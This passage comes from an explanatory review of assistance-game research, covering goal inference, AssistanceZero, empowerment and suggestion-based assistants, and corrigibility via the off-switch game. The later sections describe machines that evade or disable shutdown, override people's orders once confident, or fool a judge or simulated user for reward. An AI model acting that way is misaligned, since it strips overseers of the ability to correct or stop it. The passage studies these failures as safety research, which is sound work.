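(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward achieved)

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, so the pair's regret is measured against 63% of the best possible total. Over T rounds, the regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the human and the assistant start with a shared code that translates sequences of her actions into assistant policies, the regret grows only in proportion to √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret per round after 10,000 rounds would be 0.01 with the code and 0.1 without it.

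The hardness result shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Engineers therefore cannot guarantee optimal decisions in reasonable computing time for every assistance game. Near-perfect assistance may still be possible in a particular kitchen, because the limit applies to worst cases as games grow.

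The positive result also has demanding conditions. The assistant must observe the reward from each round, which a shopping assistant often cannot do, and the human must follow a learning algorithm too. Her algorithm should change its policy rarely, while the assistant's should adapt quickly. This division of work is sensible, but few people would do their share of the calculations every week.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also from July 2026, takes the opposite approach and looks for games that are easy to solve exactly. Its method assumes that the robot will know the goal after one more human action. Under that assumption, it needs only the value of every joint action for each known goal, the value of the human's actions if she were working alone, and a short chain of reasoning about how the human and robot would interpret each other.

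The trolley has 16 joint actions, so computing these values in advance would take 800,000 updates for the pair and 200,000 for the woman alone. Each decision afterwards would need only a few hundred simple calculations. The assumption that uncertainty will vanish is usually too optimistic. It does no harm when every goal has its own free signal, but four actions cannot provide signals for ten products. The paper's guarantee could therefore apply only after earlier evidence had reduced the candidates to four or fewer.

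### Recognising a goal without planning

Inferring the goal can be slow if the machine has to compute how a rational person would pursue every candidate. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses imitation instead, training one policy for each possible goal from demonstrations labelled with that goal. Given part of a new path, the system compares the person's actions with those of every policy and picks the goal whose policy matches best. This takes one pass through each policy network and no planning.

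The method can also learn habits that a model of rational behaviour would miss. In the paper's example, two routes to a grocery are equally short, but a man always takes the one through the park. If he sets off in the other direction, he is probably going to work. A system that assumed only that he walks efficiently would give both destinations about the same probability.

Elhadad and colleagues tested three forms of imitation in a small grid world and with a simulated robot arm. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false recognitions. In the grid, when the simulated walker had a consistent preference between equally short routes, their systems were almost perfect, while an older system based on optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5. With inefficient walkers, six goals and 30% of the path visible, behaviour cloning scored 0.84 and the older system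 0.57. But with only two goals and 10% of the path visible, the older system scored slightly higher, 0.83 to 0.80.

The inefficient walkers were artificial, made by inserting extra turns before each action. The system also cannot recognise a goal outside its list, and someone has to label each demonstration with what the person was trying to do, because behaviour alone cannot establish it. An engineer who can get these labels could combine this kind of recognition with stored plans to build an assistant that infers goals and never plans while in use.

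### How people combine copying and inference

People face the same choice when they learn from one another. In *Playing to win or playing to learn?*, Witt, Vasama and colleagues describe a proposal by Wu, Vélez and Cushman that strategies for social learning trade off computation against flexibility. This resembles bounded optimality. Copying a choice takes little computation. Inferring what someone values takes more, but it also helps when the learner has different options. Inferring what the other person believes about the world takes the most computation and is the most flexible.

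People can do more than copy. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), 43 people watched others choose between slot machines that paid out food. The participants knew which foods each player liked but never saw what the machines paid out. One player shared the participant's tastes and the other had opposite tastes, so copying the second player would have led to the wrong food.

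Participants chose the best machine for themselves about equally often after watching either player. A model in which people infer the machines' payouts fitted their choices better than one in which they imitate, even when the imitation model could reverse the choices of the player with opposite tastes. The difference was clearest for the middle-ranked machine, where reversing choices works badly. Participants already knew the players' preferences and used them to infer facts about the world, whereas an assistant usually has to use facts about the world to infer preferences. The experiment by Collette and colleagues is therefore evidence that people can reason about the causes of behaviour, but it doesn't show how well they infer unknown goals.

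Witt and colleagues made copying unreliable in a different way. In their card game, 71 participants watched a player who knew the value of every card, then chose from three cards themselves. The card the player had chosen was always available, but the other two could differ from the player's options, so copying was sometimes a mistake. Once in each round, the ranking of the cards reversed. A participant who realised this could adjust at once, but one who had learned only the old values would need time to unlearn them.

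Participants copied less when copying was a mistake. In games with more cards, they copied more often when they should not have, as one would expect if harder problems push people towards strategies that take less effort. After a reversal, in rounds where copying was a mistake, they did about as well as a simulated learner that could infer the reversal, and better than one that could infer only values. But overall they chose the best card 57% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always copied. The researchers had not yet fitted the models to individual choices, so the match in performance is weak evidence about how people were thinking.

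A more direct test of costs and benefits found no effect. In *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman reasoned that if inferring goals takes effort, people should do it more when more money is at stake. In their fishing game, three boats tended to catch different kinds of fish, and only one kind was valuable at a time. A mentor knew which kind was valuable and always chose the better of the two boats available. In half the blocks, a valuable fish was worth ten times as much as in the other half.

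In their simulations, goal inference had the greatest advantage over gradual imitation when the valuable fish changed every five to ten days. With few changes, imitation had time to catch up, and with constant changes neither method was reliable. In the experiment, the valuable fish changed every six or seven days.

Each block included a choice that could distinguish the two strategies. The mentor twice chose a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish, because the only alternative had no chance, and once chose a boat with an 80% chance. The participant then had to choose between those two boats. A participant who copied the mentor's most recent or most frequent choice would pick the 20% boat, while one who inferred which fish was valuable would pick the 80% boat.

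The 226 participants made the choice consistent with goal inference 62% of the time, and raising the stakes made no detectable difference (p = 0.84). The model that best described their behaviour mixed goal inference with copying the mentor's last choice, with a weight on goal inference of 0.64 at low stakes and 0.63 at high stakes. People seem to use both strategies, but this experiment provides no evidence that they switch between them by weighing effort against reward.

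Copying may also take more mental effort than the theory assumes. Levy and colleagues cite research in which other primates mainly pursued the goals they inferred, while only humans copied actions in fine detail. But they think the most likely explanation for their own result is that inferring goals in the fishing game was so easy that people had little reason to avoid it. The participants already knew which boat caught which fish, and had very little to plan. In the shop with 100 squares, too, identifying the goal took only a few observations, and nearly all the computation went into planning. A game that required people to plan a long route to the inferred goal would better test whether they copy to save effort.

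## Experiments with assistants that infer the user's goal

The assistance games discussed so far have been small. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether a particular large game may be manageable despite the worst-case limits on efficient algorithms. They used an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### A house the assistant can't see

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. A person and an assistant move around the grid, placing and breaking blocks. The person can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant cannot. Both players gain a point for each change that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and lose one for each change that takes it further away. They can't talk to each other, so the assistant learns about the house only from what the person does.

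The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked, and the researchers set some of the houses aside for testing. Some help requires little knowledge of the goal. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific knowledge.

If the researchers fix a model of how the person behaves, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. They first tried to solve it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error and does not plan ahead. PPO easily learned to build the house when it was visible, but the basic version gave no help when the house was hidden.

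The researchers blame the noisy reward. If one in ten of an untrained assistant's blocks is right, each block loses 0.8 points on average. Doing nothing loses none, so the clearest thing for the assistant to learn early on is to stop building. The shared score also depends on everything the person does, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. PPO has to use this one signal to learn both what the person is building and how to help.

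The assistant did slightly better, building 7% of the house, when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal that encouraged correct placements. But the first change alters the game in a way that the researchers warn could be dangerous, because an assistant with its own score may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

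### Predicting first, then planning

AssistanceZero, the researchers' algorithm, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the next state and reward for each move, but in an assistance game the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't observe.

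AssistanceZero's network makes four predictions from the history of the game. Like AlphaZero's network, it predicts which actions are promising and how many points are still to come. It also predicts what the person will do next and which block belongs at each location in the finished house.

The search uses these predictions to simulate futures. In each simulation, it picks a promising action for the assistant, samples the person's response from the predicted actions, and works out the new arrangement of blocks. It scores each step using the predicted house and continues until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where it adds the network's estimate of the points still to come. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

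Suppose the network gives an empty location a 0.7 probability of needing stone, 0.2 of needing glass and 0.1 of staying empty. Placing stone is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, placing glass is worth −0.6, and leaving the location alone is worth 0. If the probability of stone were below one-half, the assistant would do better to wait, since the person's next few blocks might show what belongs there.

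During training, the assistant plays many games with a simulated person. Its network learns to predict the blueprint, the person's actions and the points the pair will go on to earn, and to prefer the actions that the search chose. The assistant needs some memory of the game to use the person's earlier actions in its predictions. In a smaller test, a version without memory gave no measurable help, while the full version built 25% of the house.

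The search was necessary only during training. When the researchers switched it off afterwards and let the network choose actions directly, the results did not get worse. The trained assistant can therefore make each decision with one pass through the network, like the network in the shop example that learned to imitate a planner.

### A simulated person to practise with

AssistanceZero needs far more practice than a real person would tolerate, so Laidlaw and colleagues built a simulated person. They recorded five people playing 18 games. In half the games, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint.

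The researchers compared eight human models. Two used reinforcement learning to earn as many points as possible, and one of these, trained with PPO, approximated the exponential choice model. Three were clones of the recorded players. The last three used piKL, which searches for high-scoring actions but starts from a clone's predictions, so it plans ahead while still behaving like a person. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error is the logarithmic loss on the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

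| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The two models optimized only for points built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The clone made the best predictions but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors added up. Adding planning to the clone made its speed realistic and reduced its accuracy only slightly.

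The choice of human model also affected the assistants. Those trained with piKL partners generally worked best with the other simulated people, while those trained with the pure point-seekers worked worst. This is a reason for caution about the exponential model, which produced a poor training partner here. It also means that AssistanceZero itself relies on imitation to learn how people behave, before using inference and planning to decide what the assistant should do.

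### AssistanceZero against imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation. For the first, they had the clone play 10,000 games, removed the blueprints from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. Like a code-completion tool, this assistant acts when it is confident about what the person will do next. For the second, they trained the same network further on the recorded actions of the experienced player who had helped people build, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning. They tried 540 combinations of training settings to improve this assistant's performance.

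The table combines two sets of tests on new houses. "Actions" counts the blocks that the simulated person placed or broke.

| Assistant | Simulated person | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | Clone | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | Clone | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | Clone | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
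| None | Clone with planning | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates the builder | Clone with planning | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates the expert assistant | Clone with planning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | Clone with planning | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 27% of her actions. The two imitators saved about 2%.

The researchers then recruited 16 people, which makes this a stronger test than the navigation experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where all the humans were simulated. Each participant received a different house from the test set and built it five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, the participant worked alone, with the imitator of the expert, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The researchers varied the order of these four builds so that practice would not favour one condition,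 and did not tell participants which assistant was which.

Participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at an average of 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

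A perfect clone of the human expert would presumably have matched the expert's score of about 4.0, and so beaten AssistanceZero. The experiment therefore shows that inference and planning, with plenty of simulated practice, did much better than copying a skilled assistant from nine recorded games, but not that inferring goals is better than copying in general. Needing few recordings is still a practical advantage, since simulated practice is easier to get than recordings of experts. But the imitator might have improved a great deal with more recordings, or with DAgger, in which the expert would have corrected its mistakes.

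Laidlaw and colleagues also made no comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They explain that raters would have had to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

The game also suited preference inference in several ways. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant could learn what kinds of house to expect. Every block was either right or wrong. The participants had a complete blueprint, so none of them was undecided or changed their mind halfway through. The assistant had to work with real people after practising only with simulated ones, but only in one small world with one kind of task.

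### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers think an assistant can help people without working out what they want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues train an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning how much their actions affect what happens next.

Some experiments measure a person's control over her surroundings by how much information her action gives about a later state. Suppose a woman in a shop can turn left or right, but a crate blocks the left aisle, so she ends up on the right whichever way she turns. Her action then gives no information about where she ends up. If the assistant moves the crate and she turns each way half the time, her action gives one bit. An assistant that tries to increase this control therefore has a reason to move the crate even if it doesn't know what she came to buy.

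The measure depends on how she actually behaves. If she always turns right, her action carries no information even after the crate is gone. The measure therefore works best when a person's actions vary, or when the assistant serves many people with different goals.

Myers and colleagues prove that greater empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on the reward people receive, provided that every state is reachable, the assistant looks far enough ahead, and people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. The guarantee applies to the average over all those goals, so it is weak evidence that the assistant will help a particular person with a particular goal.

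The experiments tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare meals together. The simulated human was a model trained to imitate real players. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
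| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens and in the harder versions of a puzzle where the assistant moves obstacles out of a person's way. However, the reward-inference assistant was no better than random actions in two of the kitchens, so beating it is weak evidence against inferring goals in general. That assistant was also much simpler than AssistanceZero, and the study involved no real people.

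*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to code completion. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what they wanted. The researchers instead have the assistant write the predictable code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

To train the assistant, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how probable the rest of the text is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch after the cut whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The total probability is about 0.85 for the first three and 0.42 for all four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

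In simulations, a language model played the programmer and tried to solve 554 competition problems. The new assistant raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained model limited to suggestions of at most 20 tokens. Fourteen of them said they would enjoy using the new assistant more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and they later deleted less of the code they had accepted from the new assistant.

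The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. At those acceptance rates, each participant accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other model's. People seem to have preferred the new assistant largely because it interrupted them less with unwanted text.

This assistant is justified in terms of empowerment, but it learns by imitation, with a rule about when to stop. The Minecraft assistant that imitated builders also acted only when it was confident about the person's next action, and it was almost useless. The results may differ because code has more long stretches that anyone would write the same way than a house does. Ellis and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one that infers the programmer's goal, and they tested it only on competition problems, which differ from most everyday programming.

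People do not always want more control. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them. Someone who is cutting down on coffee may ask her assistant to lock the cupboard. An assistant that is designed only to maximise her options has a reason to refuse, while one that infers what she wants can recognise that she is giving up an option on purpose. It also matters whose control the assistant increases, since giving one person more can leave others with less.

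### Assistants that only make suggestions

The programmer could reject any suggestion, as users of many assistants can. Dieckow and Murena (2026) show in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that such an assistant can do harm even if it always suggests the best action, because a person may follow the first part of a plan and not the rest.

Their example works for coffee too. Suppose the woman can buy instant coffee, which is worth 0.5 to her, or beans, which are worth 1 if she chooses the right one of two grinds and −1 if she chooses the wrong one. Left alone, she buys instant coffee, because she would pick a grind at random and the beans would be worth 0 on average.

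The best plan is to buy beans and grind them correctly, so the assistant suggests each step in turn. If she follows each suggestion with probability α (alpha), her average result is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

If α is 0.25, this comes to about 0.44, less than she would get with no help. The assistant sometimes persuades her to buy beans but usually fails to persuade her to grind them properly. Its advice makes her better off only if she follows more than half its suggestions, and otherwise it should recommend the instant coffee.

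Dieckow and Murena prove that if an assistant knows how often the user accepts advice and what the user does when ignoring it, the best suggestions for that user never leave them worse off than no help. An assistant that doesn't know these things can start with a belief about them and update it after each of the user's actions. In a simulated navigation task, an assistant that did this clearly beat one that always suggested the best action, as long as the user accepted no more than 30% of suggestions. It did about as well as an assistant that knew the user's behaviour from the start. The most damaging mistake was to greatly overestimate how often the user would follow advice.

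A person may also reject a good suggestion because it takes too much effort to check. A programmer might like the result of a complete rewrite of her code but refuse it because she can't tell whether it works. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that she accepts as

P(accept) = σ( κ × [ gain in value − ρ × g(d) ] )

Here d is the size of the change, g(d) is the effort of checking it, and ρ (rho) is how much that effort puts her off. The parameter κ (kappa) plays the same role as β in the exponential choice model, and σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one-half.

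Suppose a change of size d improves the code by d and takes effort d² to check, with ρ at 0.5 and κ at 1. She accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, a change of size 2 half the time, and a change of size 3 only 18% of the time. The assistant should propose a small change to get her to accept, but a change of size 3 is best for learning how much checking puts her off. By the usual statistical measure, her response to a change of size 3 is about three times as informative as her response to a change of size 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one she will probably reject.

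Their planner looks two proposals ahead and calculates how each possible response would change its belief about the user. In a simulated task where checking was difficult, it succeeded 51.5% of the time. A planner that made the same inferences but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded 21.5% of the time, and one with perfect information about the user succeeded 99% of the time. In a second task, the planner succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a version that looked equally far ahead but didn't account for what the first response would reveal. When checking was easier, the extra planning gave no benefit.

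Neither study of suggestions included real people, and in the study by Zhu and colleagues the simulated users followed exactly the model the assistant assumed. Even so, an assistant can know precisely what someone wants and still give bad advice if it doesn't know which advice she will follow or can judge. The simulated customers in the CoShop experiment had a similar difficulty when they failed to recognise the right item among the recommendations.

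### What a trained network actually learns

AssistanceZero has separate outputs for the hidden goal and the person's next action, so an engineer can check them. Language models have no such outputs, and Rohin Shah, who helped make the case for assistance in 2020, gives this as his main reason for not working on assistance games. He still thinks they are a good framework, and he would be more enthusiastic if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

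He argues that deep learning searches for a program that scores well in training, and that the intelligent part of the system is the program it finds. To get the safety benefits of assistance, that program would itself have to be uncertain about what people want and learn more by observing them. But training only constrains how the program behaves on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason about people's preferences.

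Suppose an engineer trains a shopping assistant on weeks when coffee costs 1 or 2. The assistant should ask the woman how much she minds spending money, but only when the price is 2. One program might learn to work out whether her answer could change what it buys, while another might learn to ask whenever coffee costs more than usual. Both would behave identically in training. If the price then rises to 3, the assistant should buy nothing whether her weight on money is 0.5 or 1, so the first program stops asking and the second asks a pointless question. That mistake is harmless, but a network could learn other shortcuts that fail more seriously.

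An assistant's good results don't establish that its network's choices depend on a belief about the person's goal. AssistanceZero explicitly uses its predictions of the house to choose actions when its search is switched on, but the network chooses directly when the search is off. In their tests, the researchers could not detect a difference in how well the two versions helped.

The objection applies equally to networks trained by imitation, so it is not a reason to prefer them. The measured benefits also stand, because the Minecraft assistant saved people work however its network computed its actions. But the objection does undermine the inference that a system trained in an assistance game will therefore behave like an ideal assistant in new situations.

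Hadfield-Menell was similarly cautious in his 2021 interview on AXRP. He described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, useful for studying how people communicate goals to machines and what can go wrong. He thought engineers could easily build some near-term systems this way, with benefits such as letting companies pursue richer goals than the ones they can easily measure. But he did not think this approach would meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, because current methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty that would matter in a very advanced system.

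AssistanceZero is some evidence that methods for tracking uncertainty have improved since then. But tracking uncertainty in Minecraft is easier than the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses suggest, because the score is a sum over blocks. The network can therefore give separate probabilities for each location instead of one for each house. People's preferences about most things are harder to split into separate parts.

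### Training language models in assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to apply their approach to language models. The messages in a conversation would be the players' actions. The hidden goal would be a task description drawn from a large collection, and a second language model would play the person who wants the task done. At the end of the conversation, a third model would judge against the description whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

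They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, because the reward depends on the whole conversation and the assistant doesn't know the task at the start. They also expect less deception. An assistant that tricked the simulated person into thinking it had succeeded would gain nothing, because the judge would compare the result with the real task. Hidden tests would give it a reason to fix bugs that the person hadn't noticed. These benefits depend on the judge, however, and an assistant might learn to fool a language-model judge just as it might learn to fool a human rater.

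Several studies have tried parts of this proposal. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) sets up a small game in which a simulated user has a private interpretation of an ambiguous question. The assistant can ask for clarification, give one answer or cover several interpretations at once. It also receives numbers that set the penalties for these choices, so a developer can adjust how readily it asks.

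*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer to the full proposal. A small language model was trained by reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations with simulated users, each of whom had a particular intention. Every version trained this way satisfied users better than the original model. The best assistants were those rewarded by the simulated user instead of a separate judge, and they also took less computation to train. But an assistant rewarded by the simulated user may be able to earn that reward by misleading the user, which is the problem Laidlaw and colleagues wanted the judge to solve.

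The simulated users are another weak point. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to play the person, possibly after further training on real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained as assistants play users poorly when only prompted to do so. A model trained on what real users had written was more realistic, and assistants performed worse when talking to it. The Minecraft experiment also suggests that realistic simulated users matter, because assistants that practised with unrealistic partners were less helpful to others.

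*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that most work that trains assistants with simulated users still relies on language models role-playing as those users. The paper describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects a trained assistant's ability to work with real people. For the proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues, that choice may matter as much as the rules of the game, because an assistant can learn to ask good questions only if the simulated users answer them as people would.

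## Whether preference learners are safer than imitators

An assistant that usually helps can still do serious harm if nobody can stop it when it goes wrong. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) says that being able to turn a machine off is the core of the control problem. He expects a machine that is uncertain about people's interests to let them turn it off, and he thinks that training machines to imitate people gives them goals they should not have. Other researchers dispute both claims.

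### The off-switch game

In one of Russell's examples, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for the woman it serves. She knows what the booking is worth to her, but the assistant considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the machine three options in such a case. It can act at once, which bypasses the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

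Acting at once is worth the midpoint of the range, which is 10. If the assistant defers and the woman decides correctly, the booking goes ahead only when its value is positive. This happens with probability 0.6, and the average value is then 30, so

value of deferring = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The booking has a 0.4 chance of being bad for her, and a bad booking leaves her worse off by 20 on average. Deferring therefore beats acting by 0.4 × 20 = 8, the average loss she prevents.

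Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the machine's other options, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The person's decision gives the machine information it lacks, just as asking the woman how much she minds spending money does.

The result depends on her decision being linked to the value of the action. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, waiting would be worth only 5, and the assistant would do better to protect itself. A machine with a fixed objective is in much the same position when a person might switch it off, because the person's decision gives it no new information about that objective. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the machine has a reason to prevent the person from switching it off.

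### When the person decides wrongly

Suppose the woman makes the wrong choice with probability e, however much is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, study errors of this kind for any belief the machine might have. She now approves a good booking with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so

value of deferring = (1 − e) × 0.6 × 30 − e × 0.4 × 20 = 18 − 26e

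This falls below 10 when e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. Above that value, the assistant should book the hotel without asking her.

In this example, only wrong refusals can make deferring worse than acting, because a wrong approval leads to the booking the assistant would have made anyway. If she approved everything, deferring would be worth 10, the same as acting. The assistant would still defer if she never approved a bad booking, unless she refused more than 44% of the good ones.

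Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the exponential choice model instead, which makes deferring more attractive. Under this model, even if the woman is wrong about 35% of the time overall, deferring is worth about 10.3, because most of her mistakes concern bookings that matter little to her.

They also describe a case in which a machine should not defer. A self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with its driving.

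### Deference fades with learning

An adult can end up in the toddler's position if the machine becomes confident enough. Suppose the assistant learns more about the woman's taste in hotels, which narrows the range of possible values but leaves its average estimate at 10. The table shows how often she can be wrong before the assistant stops deferring to her.

| Possible values of the booking | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she is always right | Error rate at which deference ends |
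|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −2 to 22 | 10 | 10.08 | 0.8% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an obstacle to making machines correctable through uncertainty about their objectives. People might tell a machine to accept shutdown because they know something about its objective that it doesn't. But the machine may do even better by observing them to learn the objective. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer.

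Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation. In their game, the machine can learn about its objective only from the person's use of the off switch. If it had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Shah argues that this behaviour would be fine in a well-specified assistant, one that considers the right set of possible preferences and has an accurate model of the human. If a toddler in a tantrum wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler should not act on the wish. Likewise, an assistant that overrides a mistaken order may be doing what the person really wants.

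He also isn't worried that such an assistant would eventually pursue what amounts to a fixed reward. People distrust fixed rewards because they expect to specify them wrongly, whereas this assistant would have strong reasons to get the reward right first. If it had a billion years of useful work ahead, a thousand years of study would take only a millionth of that time, and would be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the work.

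Shah's reply is convincing if the assistant is well specified, but people want an off switch mainly in case it isn't. He accepts that nobody knows how to specify the possible rewards and the human model correctly, and that a small error in the model might lead to a catastrophic reward. He agrees that the margin for error is narrower if people can't switch the machine off. But he doubts that a small error would easily produce a machine willing to murder people, since there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

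The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with a machine that is meant to serve human preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. Such a machine might ask people about colours, but their answers could not lead it to stop making paperclips.

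### A machine that is confidently wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example of a similar failure. A machine can do a safe task worth 1 or a risky task worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value the risky task has and can give the machine orders. But there is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer wrote a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the machine scores the −50 as 54.

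The faulty machine treats the risky task as worth either 2 or 54, and it can use an order only to work out which. Both values are higher than those of the safe task and of shutting down, which is worth 0, so no order can change what the machine does. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky task is actually worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the person does worse on average than if she had never used the machine, whatever orders she gives.

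An off switch helps if a shutdown order overrides the machine's own calculation. The person can then ask for the safe task and shut the machine down if it starts the risky one. This strategy earns 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

But a faulty machine that can avoid the switch will do so, because it assigns a small probability to someone mistakenly interrupting a task it rates as valuable. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a machine that works properly would shut down too and do nothing useful. The designer could instead make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to the reward for carrying on. Trivial details would then determine the outcome, because the machine would avoid the switch whenever the benefit of doing so even slightly outweighed the drawbacks.

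The proofs by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't cover Carey's machine because they assume that the machine's beliefs are correct. A machine that gave some probability to the correct reward function might learn from the shutdown order, but Carey's machine gives that function zero probability. Carey argues that to be safe in this way, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He concludes that the theorems can't replace a working shutdown button.

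Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but help the person less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of the usual criteria for a correctable machine across a broad class of decision problems. Nayebi therefore gives the machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and, last, doing its task.

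In this design, no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. If the woman in the hotel example decided wrongly half the time, the assistant would still defer, although deferring would be worth 5 and acting 10. This loss follows from making deference independent of the machine's estimate of her judgement. Nayebi claims guarantees that extend to tasks with many steps and incomplete information. But such a machine would defer because a designer had ranked deference first, so the proposal gives little support to the idea that uncertainty about preferences is enough.

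### When asking has a cost

Even when its beliefs are correct and the person's judgement is good, a machine may act without asking if asking takes up the person's time. Suppose the woman is wrong 10% of the time, so deferring to her is worth 15.4. If the time and annoyance of being asked reduce that value by more than 5.4, the assistant should book the hotel without asking.

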